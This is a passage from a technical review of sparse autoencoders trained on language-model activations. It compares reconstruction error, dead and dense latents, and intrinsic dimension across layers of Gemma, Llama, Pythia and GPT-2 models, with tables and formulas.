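Under the old penalty, every extra active latent cost $\lambda$, however many were already active. Here the cost depends on the current number $n$. Treating $n$ as continuous, one more latent costs about

$$\frac{4\lambda}{L^\star}\,(n-L^\star).$$

With a target of 50, an extra latent costs nothing at 50, $0.8\lambda$ at 60 and $4\lambda$ at 100. Below 50 the cost is negative, so the training loss rewards the SAE for using more latents. (McDougall and colleagues describe the new penalty as about as strong as the old one at twice the target, but the formula as printed makes it four times as strong there.)

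The SAE settles where using one more latent would raise the penalty as much as it lowers reconstruction error. That point is somewhat above the target L0, and further above it at layers where extra latents are more useful. L0 therefore still varies slightly with layer, but it mostly reflects the target the trainers chose. If the penalty applies to each token separately, as the formula suggests, it also discourages the SAE from using many latents on complicated tokens and few on simple ones, which would make these JumpReLU SAEs behave a little more like TopK ones.

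A second penalty targets latents that fire very often. Because the latents' firing frequencies add up to L0, the trainers can use the same gradient estimate to reduce the highest frequencies. With an aggressive version, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They plot firing frequencies for residual SAEs at several depths and model sizes, measured on 50,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. The penalty explains the absence of dense latents here, whereas the depth at which they disappeared in Bloom's GPT-2 suite could reflect something about the layers.

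The release has SAEs with target L0 values of 10 and 100 for every layer. Four layers of each model also have SAEs with targets of 10, 50 and 150. The paper plots error against L0 only for the middle of each model, so its results show little about the effect of depth. Delisle and Tan evaluated SAEs from both Gemma Scope releases at three depths, using 128-token Wikipedia passages and excluding start, end and padding tokens. All the SAEs below have 16,384 latents.

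| Model | Layer | L0 | FVU | FVU outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 58 | 0.061 | 0.130 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 61 | 0.124 | 0.274 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22 | 62 | 0.200 | 0.273 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 114 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 127 | 0.181 | 0.282 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35 | 122 | 0.251 | 0.263 |

The L0 values for Gemma 3 1B are within about 6% of one another, so the new penalty makes layers easier to compare. FVU more than triples from layer 7 to layer 22, but the error outside the dominant direction doubles between layers 7 and 13 and then stays level. In all four combinations of width and sparsity that Delisle and Tan tested in this model, that error is no higher at layer 22 than at layer 13. Quality therefore declines in the first half of the model, and FVU keeps rising after that because a smaller share of the variance is easy to reconstruct.

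In Gemma 2 9B, excluding the dominant direction reverses the ranking of the layers. Layer 21, the middle of the three, has the lowest FVU but the highest error outside that direction, even though its SAE has the most active latents. The dominant direction must account for at least 36% of the variance at layer 21 to produce this gap. Layer 31, which matched layer 9 on explained variance in the earlier comparison, lies between the two later layers in the table, so its explained variance may be somewhat inflated too. In Llama Scope, also built for 50 active latents, the two errors differ by less than 6% at the layers tested.

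The error outside the dominant direction can't simply replace FVU, because it leaves out a direction the model relies on. When Delisle and Tan replaced that direction's value with its average in the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4, so an SAE that lost the direction would do great damage. But nearly every SAE reconstructs it well, so its reconstruction error is of little help in ranking layers.

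Using the same L0 at every layer is a convenience too. McDougall and colleagues also trained models that span several layers and can divide a shared budget of active latents between them. In these models, the number of active latents per layer rose through the network and dropped near the end. A suite with the same L0 everywhere may therefore give the later middle layers fewer active latents than a shared budget would.

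### A target that training missed

High explained variance is weak evidence of a good SAE when L0 is far above its target. For example, in one unfinished set of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, the training program automatically adjusts the sparsity penalty at each layer toward a target of 500 active latents out of 49,152. L0 ended near the target at layers 0 and 1, at 493 and 518. At layer 8, explained variance was 0.97, but L0 was 1,151, more than twice the target.

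This model's residual vector has only 1,536 entries, so the layer 8 SAE uses three active latents for every four entries it reconstructs. Principal component analysis would capture at least 75% of the variance, and usually far more, with 1,151 directions. By contrast, the SmolLM2 SAEs use about 46 latents for 576 entries, or one for every 12 or 13.

The penalty coefficient ended at exactly 0.005 at layers 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, which suggests that it had reached an upper limit and the program couldn't lower L0 any further. Layer 3 failed outright, ending with an L0 of about 11,400 and an explained variance of 0.75. L0 differs between layers by a factor of more than 20, so the set can't be used to rank them.

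### One dictionary for every layer

When each layer has its own SAE, some of the variation between layers could come from some training runs going better than others. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a single SAE on the residual stream of all layers. Each layer's vector is a separate training example, so a six-layer model provides six examples for every token. The SAE keeps 32 latents active for each vector.

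Long vectors from late layers could dominate such a mixture, so Lawson and colleagues standardise the activations before encoding them and train on FVU instead of raw squared error. They exclude special tokens and train on a billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection.

For Pythia-70m, which has six layers, they compare the shared SAE with separate SAEs trained in the same way. Both kinds have 32,768 latents.

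| Layer of Pythia-70m | FVU, separate SAEs | FVU, shared SAE | Added loss, separate SAEs | Added loss, shared SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.182 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.254 | 0.230 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.121 | 0.542 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.104 | 0.499 | 0.502 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.369 | 0.432 |

Sharing the dictionary increases error only slightly, by at most about a fifth, at layer 2. In both kinds of SAE, error is lowest at layer 0, dips at layer 3 and is highest at layer 4. The dip at layer 3 is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky training run, and competition between layers for latents can't be the main cause of the overall pattern.

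In Pythia-70m, added loss peaks at layer 2 and falls over the next two layers, even though layer 4 has the highest error. Over these five layers, the model doesn't follow the pattern of the larger suites, where added loss grows with depth.

The shared SAE succeeds even though the layers differ. A separate SAE trained at layer 0 leaves 38% of the variance unexplained at layer 1 and 68% at layer 4. Lawson and colleagues found that on a single prompt, many latents of the shared SAE are active at only one layer, though that layer can change from one prompt to another. Different layers thus partly use different latents from the shared dictionary. The shared SAE has no separate dead-latent rate for each layer, because a latent counts as live if it is active at any layer.

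Lawson and colleagues leave the last layer out of the comparison because they expect its vectors, which represent only the model's next-token predictions, to have a different structure. The shared SAE has an average FVU of 0.097 and an average added loss of 0.565. If those averages give all six layers equal weight, the last layer's FVU works out to about 0.04 and its added loss to about 1.4, enough to multiply perplexity by four. The last layer would then have the lowest reconstruction error but the largest increase in loss when the SAE is spliced in.

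## Where latents die and where they fire too often

The share of dead latents also varies with depth, though not in every model. About a fifth of latents are dead in the first layers of GPT-2 small, while none are dead at any layer of SmolLM2. The share also depends on the site, the width, the L0 and the training recipe, and a strong remedy for dead latents removes most of the differences between layers. Dense latents, which fire on more than a tenth of tokens, become more common in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B. Some of them carry information the model uses, so they aren't all training artefacts.

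### How a latent dies

A latent learns only from tokens on which it is active. For a ReLU latent with encoder weights $w_i$, bias $b_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the activation is $f_i(x)=\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$. The gradients of the training loss on one token are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_i}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial f_i}\,\mathbf 1[\,w_i\cdot x+b_i>0\,]\;x,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial d_i}=f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\hat x}.$$

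Both are zero whenever the encoder value $w_i\cdot x+b_i$ is negative.

A latent can die if its direction is of little use for reconstruction. On the few tokens where it fires, it adds to the error or the sparsity penalty, so training lowers its encoder value and it fires on fewer tokens. Once the value is negative on every token in the training data, neither its encoder weights nor its decoder weights receive a gradient, and the latent stays inactive. Anthropic researchers proposed a similar explanation on the Transformer Circuits Thread for latents that fire extremely rarely. They think these latents never found a useful decoder direction.

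In a TopK SAE, a latent can also be dead with a positive encoder value, if $k$ other latents always have larger values. Such a latent gets no gradient either. In both cases, the latent can fire again only if something else changes, such as a shared bias or the other latents.

Many latents are dead before training even begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split the initial encoder value into a constant part and a part that varies with the token:

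$$w_i\cdot x=w_i\cdot\mu+w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

If the average activation $\mu$ is long, the constant part dominates. Latents that point away from $\mu$ are then negative on every token, and those that point towards it fire almost all the time. The ratio that matters is $\gamma=\|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each entry. For a sample of 100,000 tokens, the predicted share of dead latents is

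$$P_{\text{ReLU}}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),\qquad P_{\text{TopK}}\approx\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),\qquad t_k=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{M}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $M$ is the width. With $\gamma=5$, $k=64$ and 8,192 latents, this gives about 20% for a ReLU SAE and 94% for a TopK one. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for the ReLU route and 0.89 for TopK.

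This share differs between layers because $\mu$ does. In ESM3, a protein model, SAEs with identical settings had over 80% dead latents in early layers and under 20% in later ones. Language models are much less affected. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents at a middle layer of each language model they tested.

Training revives some latents faster than others. In experiments on artificial activations with $\gamma=20$, latents with positive values revived within about 200,000 steps, as the latents ranked above them shrank. Latents with negative values on every token could revive only after the decoder bias, which the encoder subtracts from its input, had moved towards $\mu$. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps. Initialising the bias at the centre of the activations avoids this delay.

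### What the remedies do

Resampling gives dead latents new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a study of how latents in Pythia-70M work together, trained its SAEs for 120,000 steps. Every 25,000 steps, it resampled any latent that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.

Ghost gradients, which Bloom tried on GPT-2 small, depend on the exponential of a dead latent's encoder value. If that value is far below zero, the gradient is tiny. Simon and colleagues suspect this is why the method helps little when the average activation is large.

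The auxiliary loss known as AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct the error $e=x-\hat x$ that the live ones leave:

$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e-\hat e\|_2^2 .$$

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes a version of AuxK in which a latent counts as dead if TopK has not selected it for 10 million activation vectors. The estimate $\hat e$ uses the 256 dead latents with the highest encoder values and sets any negative values to zero. A latent whose encoder value is negative on every token therefore gets no gradient from AuxK. The method mainly helps latents whose values are positive but too small for TopK to select, and it can keep those values from falling below zero later in training. Gao and colleagues attribute most of their reduction in dead latents to AuxK combined with tied initialisation, where each latent's encoder weights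 start as a copy of its decoder direction.

K-annealing starts a TopK SAE with a large $k$ and lowers it during training. More latents are active at first, so more of them get gradients while their directions are still close to random. Some trainers report that this fixes dead latents. But lowering $k$ also means fewer latents can be active at once, and Simon and colleagues warn that this can kill live latents. A later Anthropic recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread applies the same idea to an L1 penalty, raising $\lambda$ from zero over the first 5% of training. It leaves under 1% of latents dead without resampling or ghost gradients.

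All these methods make the number of dead latents more even across layers, because layers that start with few have little room to improve. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example with TopK SAEs on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, 50 of which are active on each token.

| Layer | Dead, plain TopK | Dead, with AuxK | Normalised error, plain TopK | Normalised error, with AuxK |
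|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 78.8% | 0.3% | 0.329 | 0.298 |
| 15 | 49.3% | 0.2% | 0.334 | 0.322 |
| 23 | 47.4% | 1.0% | 0.213 | 0.202 |

Without AuxK, layer 7 has by far the most dead latents. With it, 1% or less of the latents are dead at each of the three layers, and layer 23 has the most. Reconstruction error changes much less. At layer 7, AuxK revives more than 25,000 latents but lowers the error by only 9%, and layer 23 remains much easier to reconstruct than the other two. The share of dead latents is therefore a poor predictor of how well an SAE reconstructs its layer.

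AuxK-style losses can still fail to prevent dead latents at very low L0. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, dead latents increased at an L0 of 15 even with an auxiliary loss. These latents fired occasionally, but too rarely to show up in the measurement window.

### Live latents in two Pythia models

In earlier SAEs with weaker remedies for dead latents, the share of dead latents varied more across layers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* gives the percentage of live latents at three sites in every layer of Pythia-70M, for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty and resampling.

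| Layer | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream | L0, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 40% | 41% | 59 |
| 1 | 17% | 44% | 38% | 54 |
| 2 | 12% | 31% | 27% | 108 |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 22% | 68 |
| 4 | 14% | 29% | 27% | 61 |
| 5 | 20% | 35% | 45% | 72 |

The share dips in the middle at all three sites. In the residual stream, it falls from 41% to 22%, then doubles by the last layer. L0 doesn't explain the dip, since layer 2 has the highest L0 but one of the lowest shares.

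The percentages are weak evidence of how many latents are dead, however, because the paper counts a latent as alive only if it fires at least once in a batch of 512 tokens, and rare latents usually won't fire in so few. The stated batch size may also be wrong. The SAE on the token embeddings has an L0 of about 3, which gives at most about 1,800 activations in 512 tokens, so at most about 1,800 latents can be live. The paper reports that 36% are live, so the dictionary can have no more than about 5,000 latents. If it is wider, the sample must have been larger than stated.

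*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024 preprint) lists live latents for the L1 baseline attention SAEs at three layers of Pythia-2.8B.

| Layer | Width | L0 | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 196,608 | 17.6 | 94% |
| 12 | 196,608 | 16.1 | 66% |
| 16 | 196,608 | 14.6 | 64% |
| 16 | 49,152 | 11.3 | 90% |
| 16 | 49,152 | 0.3 | 20% |

At equal width and similar L0, the share of live latents differs by about 30 points between layer 4 and the two later layers. Width matters almost as much as depth. At layer 16, a dictionary a quarter as wide has 90% live latents despite its lower L0. In the last row, extreme sparsity pressure lowers L0 to 0.3 and leaves four fifths of the latents dead.

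Here the earliest layer has the fewest dead latents, but layer 7 had the most dead latents in the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B. The two comparisons show no common trend with depth even among attention SAEs, though they also differ in model, SAE type and width.

### Attention outputs use fewer directions

Wang and colleagues propose that latents die when activations occupy too few directions. They measure this with the effective rank. First they collect 10 million activation vectors, subtract the mean and compute the singular values $\sigma_k$, which give the spread of the data along each of its main directions. They then turn these into shares and take the exponential of the entropy:

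$$p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big).$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.6, because most of the spread is along one direction.

Attention outputs typically have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 39% of directions in the attention output are enough to recover 99% of the loss caused by zeroing it. The same recovery takes 95% of directions for MLP outputs and 97% for the residual stream. Much of the difference comes from the linear map that carries the heads' outputs into the residual stream, because this map shrinks some directions far more than others.

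The ranking of the sites doesn't hold everywhere. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the residual stream has an effective rank of 990, lower than the attention output's 1,122. Qwen3-8B shows the same reversal on program code. Massive activations may cause these reversals, although Wang and colleagues excluded vectors with extreme lengths.

In the Llama Scope suite, Wang and colleagues found the most dead latents where effective rank was lowest, at all attention outputs and the last two MLP outputs. They also trained new SAEs at three layers. The figures below are for 32,768 latents.

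| Site in Llama-3.1-8B | Effective rank (of 4,096) | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 64 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 7 | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Attention, layer 15 | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Attention, layer 23 | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Residual, layer 7 | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Residual, layer 15 | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
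| Residual, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Effective rank separates attention outputs from the residual stream, but it is much less successful at ranking layers by their share of dead latents. The three residual layers have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32 their dead shares are 7%, 46% and 0.3%. A single bad training run probably doesn't explain the 46% at layer 15, because that layer also has the highest dead share of the three at half and at twice this width. For attention outputs, dead latents decrease with depth at an L0 of 32, but at L0s of 64 and 128, layer 15 has fewer than layer 23.

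At residual layer 15, raising L0 from 32 to 64 removes most of the dead latents, and raising it to 128 removes nearly all the rest. Anyone who trained only at an L0 of 32 could conclude that middle layers have the most dead latents, but at 128 they would see no difference between layers. The absolute figures also depend on training details. In another experiment in the same paper, the attention SAE at layer 15 had 37% dead latents at an L0 of 60, compared with the 55% listed here at 64.

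### Starting latents in the active subspace

If low rank causes the deaths, more latents should survive when they start in directions that the data uses. Wang and colleagues tested this with active subspace initialisation. They projected every random decoder direction onto the subspace spanned by the 768 directions with the largest singular values, then copied the result into the encoder.

For the attention output at layer 15, the number of dead latents fell from about 16,100 of 32,768 to 4. Reconstruction error fell by 5%, a larger drop than with AuxK. Starting in a random subspace of the same size made every measure worse, so the choice of directions matters.

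With about a million latents, the new initialisation reduced the share of dead ones from 87% to under 1%, but only when combined with the SparseAdam optimiser. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight. These go out of date while a latent is inactive, and when it next fires, the update can be large enough to deactivate it again. SparseAdam updates the averages only when a latent is active. Without SparseAdam, the new initialisation left more latents dead at this scale than AuxK did, though its reconstruction was still better.

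The initialisation helped little on the residual stream at layer 15. It also failed in SAEs that started with a high L0 and became sparser later, including those trained with K-annealing. Wang and colleagues saw the latents' directions drift out of the chosen subspace during the high-L0 phase in JumpReLU SAEs.

They describe the causal mechanism as unresolved. Simon and colleagues propose one for extreme cases, in which a few directions hold nearly all the variance and TopK selects the latents aligned with them over the others on almost every token. In Evo1, a genomic model, 73% of latents were dead at the start even after centring. Gradually equalising the variance across directions reduced this to zero. But four directions hold 99% of the variance in Evo1, which is far more concentrated than in the attention outputs of language models.

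### The early layers of GPT-2 small

In Bloom's suite, between 14% and 20% of the latents at layers 0 to 3 are dead, but none are dead from layer 6 onwards. Low rank and a large average activation are both unlikely reasons. After centring the activations, Simon and colleagues found no dead latents at the start of training in any of the 11 GPT-2 layers they tested, so the activations in those layers are not too concentrated for a random dictionary. Without centring, about a third of TopK latents start out dead at layer 11, yet Bloom's SAE for what is probably the same position ended up with no dead latents.

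Layer 0 is a separate case, because the 11 tested layers don't include the embeddings. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so there are enough distinct inputs for 24,576 latents, but many are rare in ordinary text. A latent that fired only on one rare token would get few gradient updates. This could explain some of the dead latents at layer 0, but layer 2 has just as many, even though its vectors already contain the output of two blocks.

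Excess width and sparsity pressure are enough to explain the pattern. The SAEs at layers 0 to 3 have an L0 of only 12 to 26 and a dictionary 32 times as large as the residual vector. In Llama's residual stream, a dictionary only eight times as large had up to 46% dead latents at an L0 of 32. Simon and colleagues showed that sparsity pressure alone can kill latents. In an image model, their centred ReLU SAE started with no dead latents and ended with about 80% dead under a strong L1 penalty. Retraining Bloom's early layers with a weaker penalty or a smaller dictionary would test this explanation. If dead latents remained at equal L0 and width, the cause would have to be something about the early activations.

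### Frequencies and dense latents

Average firing frequency adds nothing to a comparison of layers once L0 and the width $M$ are known, because the frequencies add up to L0 and their average is always $L_0/M$. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, the average is about one token in 330 at any layer. All the latents could fire at that rate, or 100 of them could fire on 30% of tokens each, supplying 30 of the 50 active latents, while the others fire on an average of about one token in 800. The average is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the shape of the frequency histogram.

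Dead latents raise the average firing rate of the live ones at a given L0, because only live latents contribute to L0. In the Llama layer 7 attention SAE with an L0 of 32, only about 3,200 latents are alive, so they fire on 1% of tokens on average, ten times the average for the full dictionary.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies dense latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B. The share of latents that are dense has brief peaks in layers 0 to 4, stays stable from layer 5 to layer 23, and rises in the last two layers. At layer 25, 21 latents of one type make up 20% of all dense latents, which implies a total of about 105, or 0.6% of the dictionary. At least 10 of the latents active on an average token at this layer are dense.

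The types change with depth.

| Type of dense latent | What it follows | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or passage | Sentence and paragraph types mostly before layer 10, passage type throughout |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Middle layers |
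| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Typically one pair of latents per SAE |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the choice of next token | Late layers, with 40% of the dense latents at layer 25 |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Dense only at the last layer, with 21 latents |

These categories cover less than half of all dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are mixtures of several sparse features.

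Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is rarely close to zero, one of the two is active on most tokens, and the pair adds almost 1 to L0.

To test whether dense latents are artefacts of training, Sun and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 25 and identified the subspace that the dense latents span. New SAEs trained on activations with this subspace removed had very few dense latents, but dense latents formed as before when they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents, which levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps.

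Dense latents therefore depend on particular directions in the activations. The experiment doesn't establish that the model uses those directions. The control removed the same number of directions but probably much less variance, so SAEs might form dense latents wherever variance is high. The experiment also covered only layer 25, where dense latents are unusually common.

Interventions provide better evidence that the model uses these latents. Removing one nullspace direction at layer 25 changed the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, far more than removing the directions of randomly chosen latents. The effect shrank when the researchers held the normalisation scale fixed, so the model seems to use the direction to adjust its confidence. In the middle layers, pushing activations along some context-binding pairs steered the model's text towards the topic the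 latent had tracked earlier in the passage.

The training method also affects which dense latents appear. In the companion report, Bloom found none after layer 5 of GPT-2 small, but Sun and colleagues found some at layer 11 with a TopK SAE. They may have read slightly different positions, but Bloom's L1 penalty is another plausible reason, because it penalizes a latent's activation on every token where it fires. Gemma Scope 2's training also penalizes frequent firing, so its histograms can't show which layers of the model have dense features.

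## Do middle layers hold more to reconstruct?

Bloom suggested that later activations in GPT-2 small may contain more features, which is the most natural explanation for why they are harder to reconstruct. Each attention block adds information from the surrounding text, such as its topic or the verb that a noun belongs to. If activations gain features from layer to layer, an SAE with a fixed number of active latents has to leave more of them out.

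Suppose an activation is the sum of $K$ features in perpendicular directions, with strengths $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge s_K$, and the SAE reproduces the $k$ strongest exactly. The share of the squared length that it misses is

$$1-\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{k}s_r^2}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}s_r^2}.$$

With 50 active latents and equally strong features, the missing share is 0.50 for 100 features and 0.75 for 200. Real strengths are probably very uneven, which reduces the effect. If the squared strengths fall off as $1/r$, the missing share is 0.13 for 100 features, 0.23 for 200 and 0.32 for 400.

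Several earlier results fit this explanation. Under a fixed sparsity penalty, extra features should raise both L0 and error, and both rose through most of GPT-2 small. In McDougall and colleagues' experiment, where layers shared a budget of active latents, later layers used more of it until near the end of the model. In Gemma 2 9B, the SAE reconstructed the first few tokens of a passage, which have little context, far better than later ones.

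But context can also remove features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) puts up to five adjectives in front of a noun and checks which of the noun's original latents stop firing. The rate of lost latents typically rises by roughly 20 percent as the five adjectives are added, and is higher in deeper layers. Deeper layers may therefore replace some features with others, so the number active on a token need not keep growing.

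### Intrinsic dimension

Researchers can also measure the complexity of activations without training an SAE. One measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a data set with almost no loss of information. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even though it sits in three-dimensional space.

A common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. For point $i$, call these distances $r_{i1}$ and $r_{i2}$, and their ratio $\mu_i=r_{i2}/r_{i1}$. In $d$ dimensions, the volume around a point grows as the $d$th power of the distance. When $d$ is large, going slightly further takes in much more space, so the second neighbour is barely further away than the first. If the points are evenly spread within each small neighbourhood, then

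$$\Pr(\mu>m)=m^{-d},\qquad \hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\mu_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of points. The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and only 1.035 in 20 dimensions.

The estimate depends on the distance scale. Noise can hide the true dimension at very short distances, and curvature can distort the estimate at long ones. A generalised version, GRIDE, compares the distances to the $k$th and $2k$th neighbours, so researchers can try several values of $k$ and choose one where the estimate levels off.

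### A peak that appears during training

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo et al., 2023) measured intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, mainly in transformers trained on proteins and images. In three protein models, intrinsic dimension peaked within roughly the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32, with higher peaks in larger models. It then fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the remaining layers and rose again at the end. The image models also had an early peak, and the two larger ones had a second, shallower peak near the end.

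The main evidence for language models comes from Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They applied GRIDE to five models, each with 32 layers and a residual vector of 4,096 entries. They took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and used the activation at the last token of each passage. In Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B, the high-dimensional phase starts at about layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, it runs from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models have another peak towards the last layer, which is lower than the first except in OLMo-7B.

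The main peak depends on both training and meaningful text. Cheng and colleagues found no peak in untrained models, and in Pythia the dimension grew and its peak sharpened during training. When they shuffled the words in the text, the dimension stayed low at every layer. Models that predicted text better tended to reach the peak at an earlier layer.

The content of the activations also changes at the peak. In the layers leading up to the peak and at the peak itself, small classifiers get worse at recovering sentence length or detecting particular words, but they reach or approach their highest accuracy on tests of grammar and meaning. The middle layers therefore seem to lose some surface information while gaining more abstract information.

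Smaller models have a similar peak. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a maximum TwoNN dimension of about 19 to 22 in each of six models whose residual vectors have 768 to 2,048 entries. In GPT-2 small, the dimension rises and then falls with depth.

### Dimension and dictionary width

A study of Gemma Scope links intrinsic dimension to SAE quality more directly. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, used 844 residual SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At each layer they fitted the error $E$ as a function of the width $M$ and L0:

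$$\log E=a+b\log M+c\log L_0+g\,\log M\,\log L_0,\qquad \alpha=-(b+g\log L_0).$$

The exponent $\alpha$ measures how much a wider dictionary helps at a given L0. Making the dictionary four times as wide cuts the error by 13% when $\alpha=0.10$ and by 7% when $\alpha=0.05$.

Zaher and colleagues expected wider dictionaries to help less at layers with a higher intrinsic dimension or more curvature. They predicted the exponent $\alpha$ at an L0 of 50 from four measures: the intrinsic dimension, two measures of curvature, and how much the dimension varies from place to place. In both models, these measures predicted the exponents of layers left out of the fit, which depth alone could not do reliably. The four measures tend to change together across a network, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial data sets in which dimension and curvature varied independently. In those data sets,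 intrinsic dimension governed how fast error fell with width.

This result describes how much extra width reduces the error, not how large the error is at any one width. Two layers can have the same $\alpha$ while one has twice the error of the other at every width. Most layers also have SAEs of only two widths, so their exponents come from a single increase in width. The error is measured relative to the raw squared length of the activation, so a large average activation can distort it, as in Llama Scope.

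### Dimension is not the length of a sparse code

We couldn't work out how many latents an SAE needs from intrinsic dimension, even with a perfect estimate of it. Three simple data sets show how far the two numbers can differ.

| Data | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension | Active latents per point | Latents in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 perpendicular directions at a time, with varying strength | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
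| Ten perpendicular directions, always active with independent strengths | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Points on a circle | 1 | 2 | up to 2 | 4 |

The last two columns show how many latents are needed for exact reconstruction. The circle needs four, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each of its two axes. The first and third data sets have the same intrinsic dimension, but one needs a dictionary 250 times as large as the other.

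Linear dimension is the number of perpendicular directions that hold nearly all the variance. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) estimates both intrinsic and linear dimension in the residual stream. Averaged over layers, linear dimension grows in proportion to the models' hidden size, while intrinsic dimension stays flat. The two measures can also change differently with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the effective rank of the residual stream, a linear measure, did not peak in the middle layers.

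Intrinsic dimension also differs in size from the number of active features. If 50 features were active on every token and their strengths varied independently, the activations would have an intrinsic dimension of about 50 around each point, but the peaks in the smaller language models are near 20. Either the strengths of active features vary together, or the samples are too sparse for the estimator to detect all the ways they vary.

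### The right number of active latents

A direct test of the content explanation would count the active features at each layer. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that the correct L0 for an SAE matches the average number of features active in the model. If L0 is too low or too high, the latents mix several features.

The first test used artificial activations with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, also limited to five active latents, had an error of 4.88. Training to reduce error therefore leads to the wrong dictionary when L0 is too low.

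A case with two features shows why. Suppose feature A is active alone on 40% of tokens, A and B are active together on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. Each has a strength of 1 when active, and their directions are perpendicular. The SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. With one latent for A and one for B, it misses one of them whenever both are active, for an average squared error of 0.4. With one latent for A and one for the sum of A and B, it makes no error, but it has no latent for B.

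In a language model nobody knows the true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. Latents that contain parts of the same features have more similar directions. They measure this with the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of the $M$ decoder directions $d_i$:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i,d_j)\right|.$$

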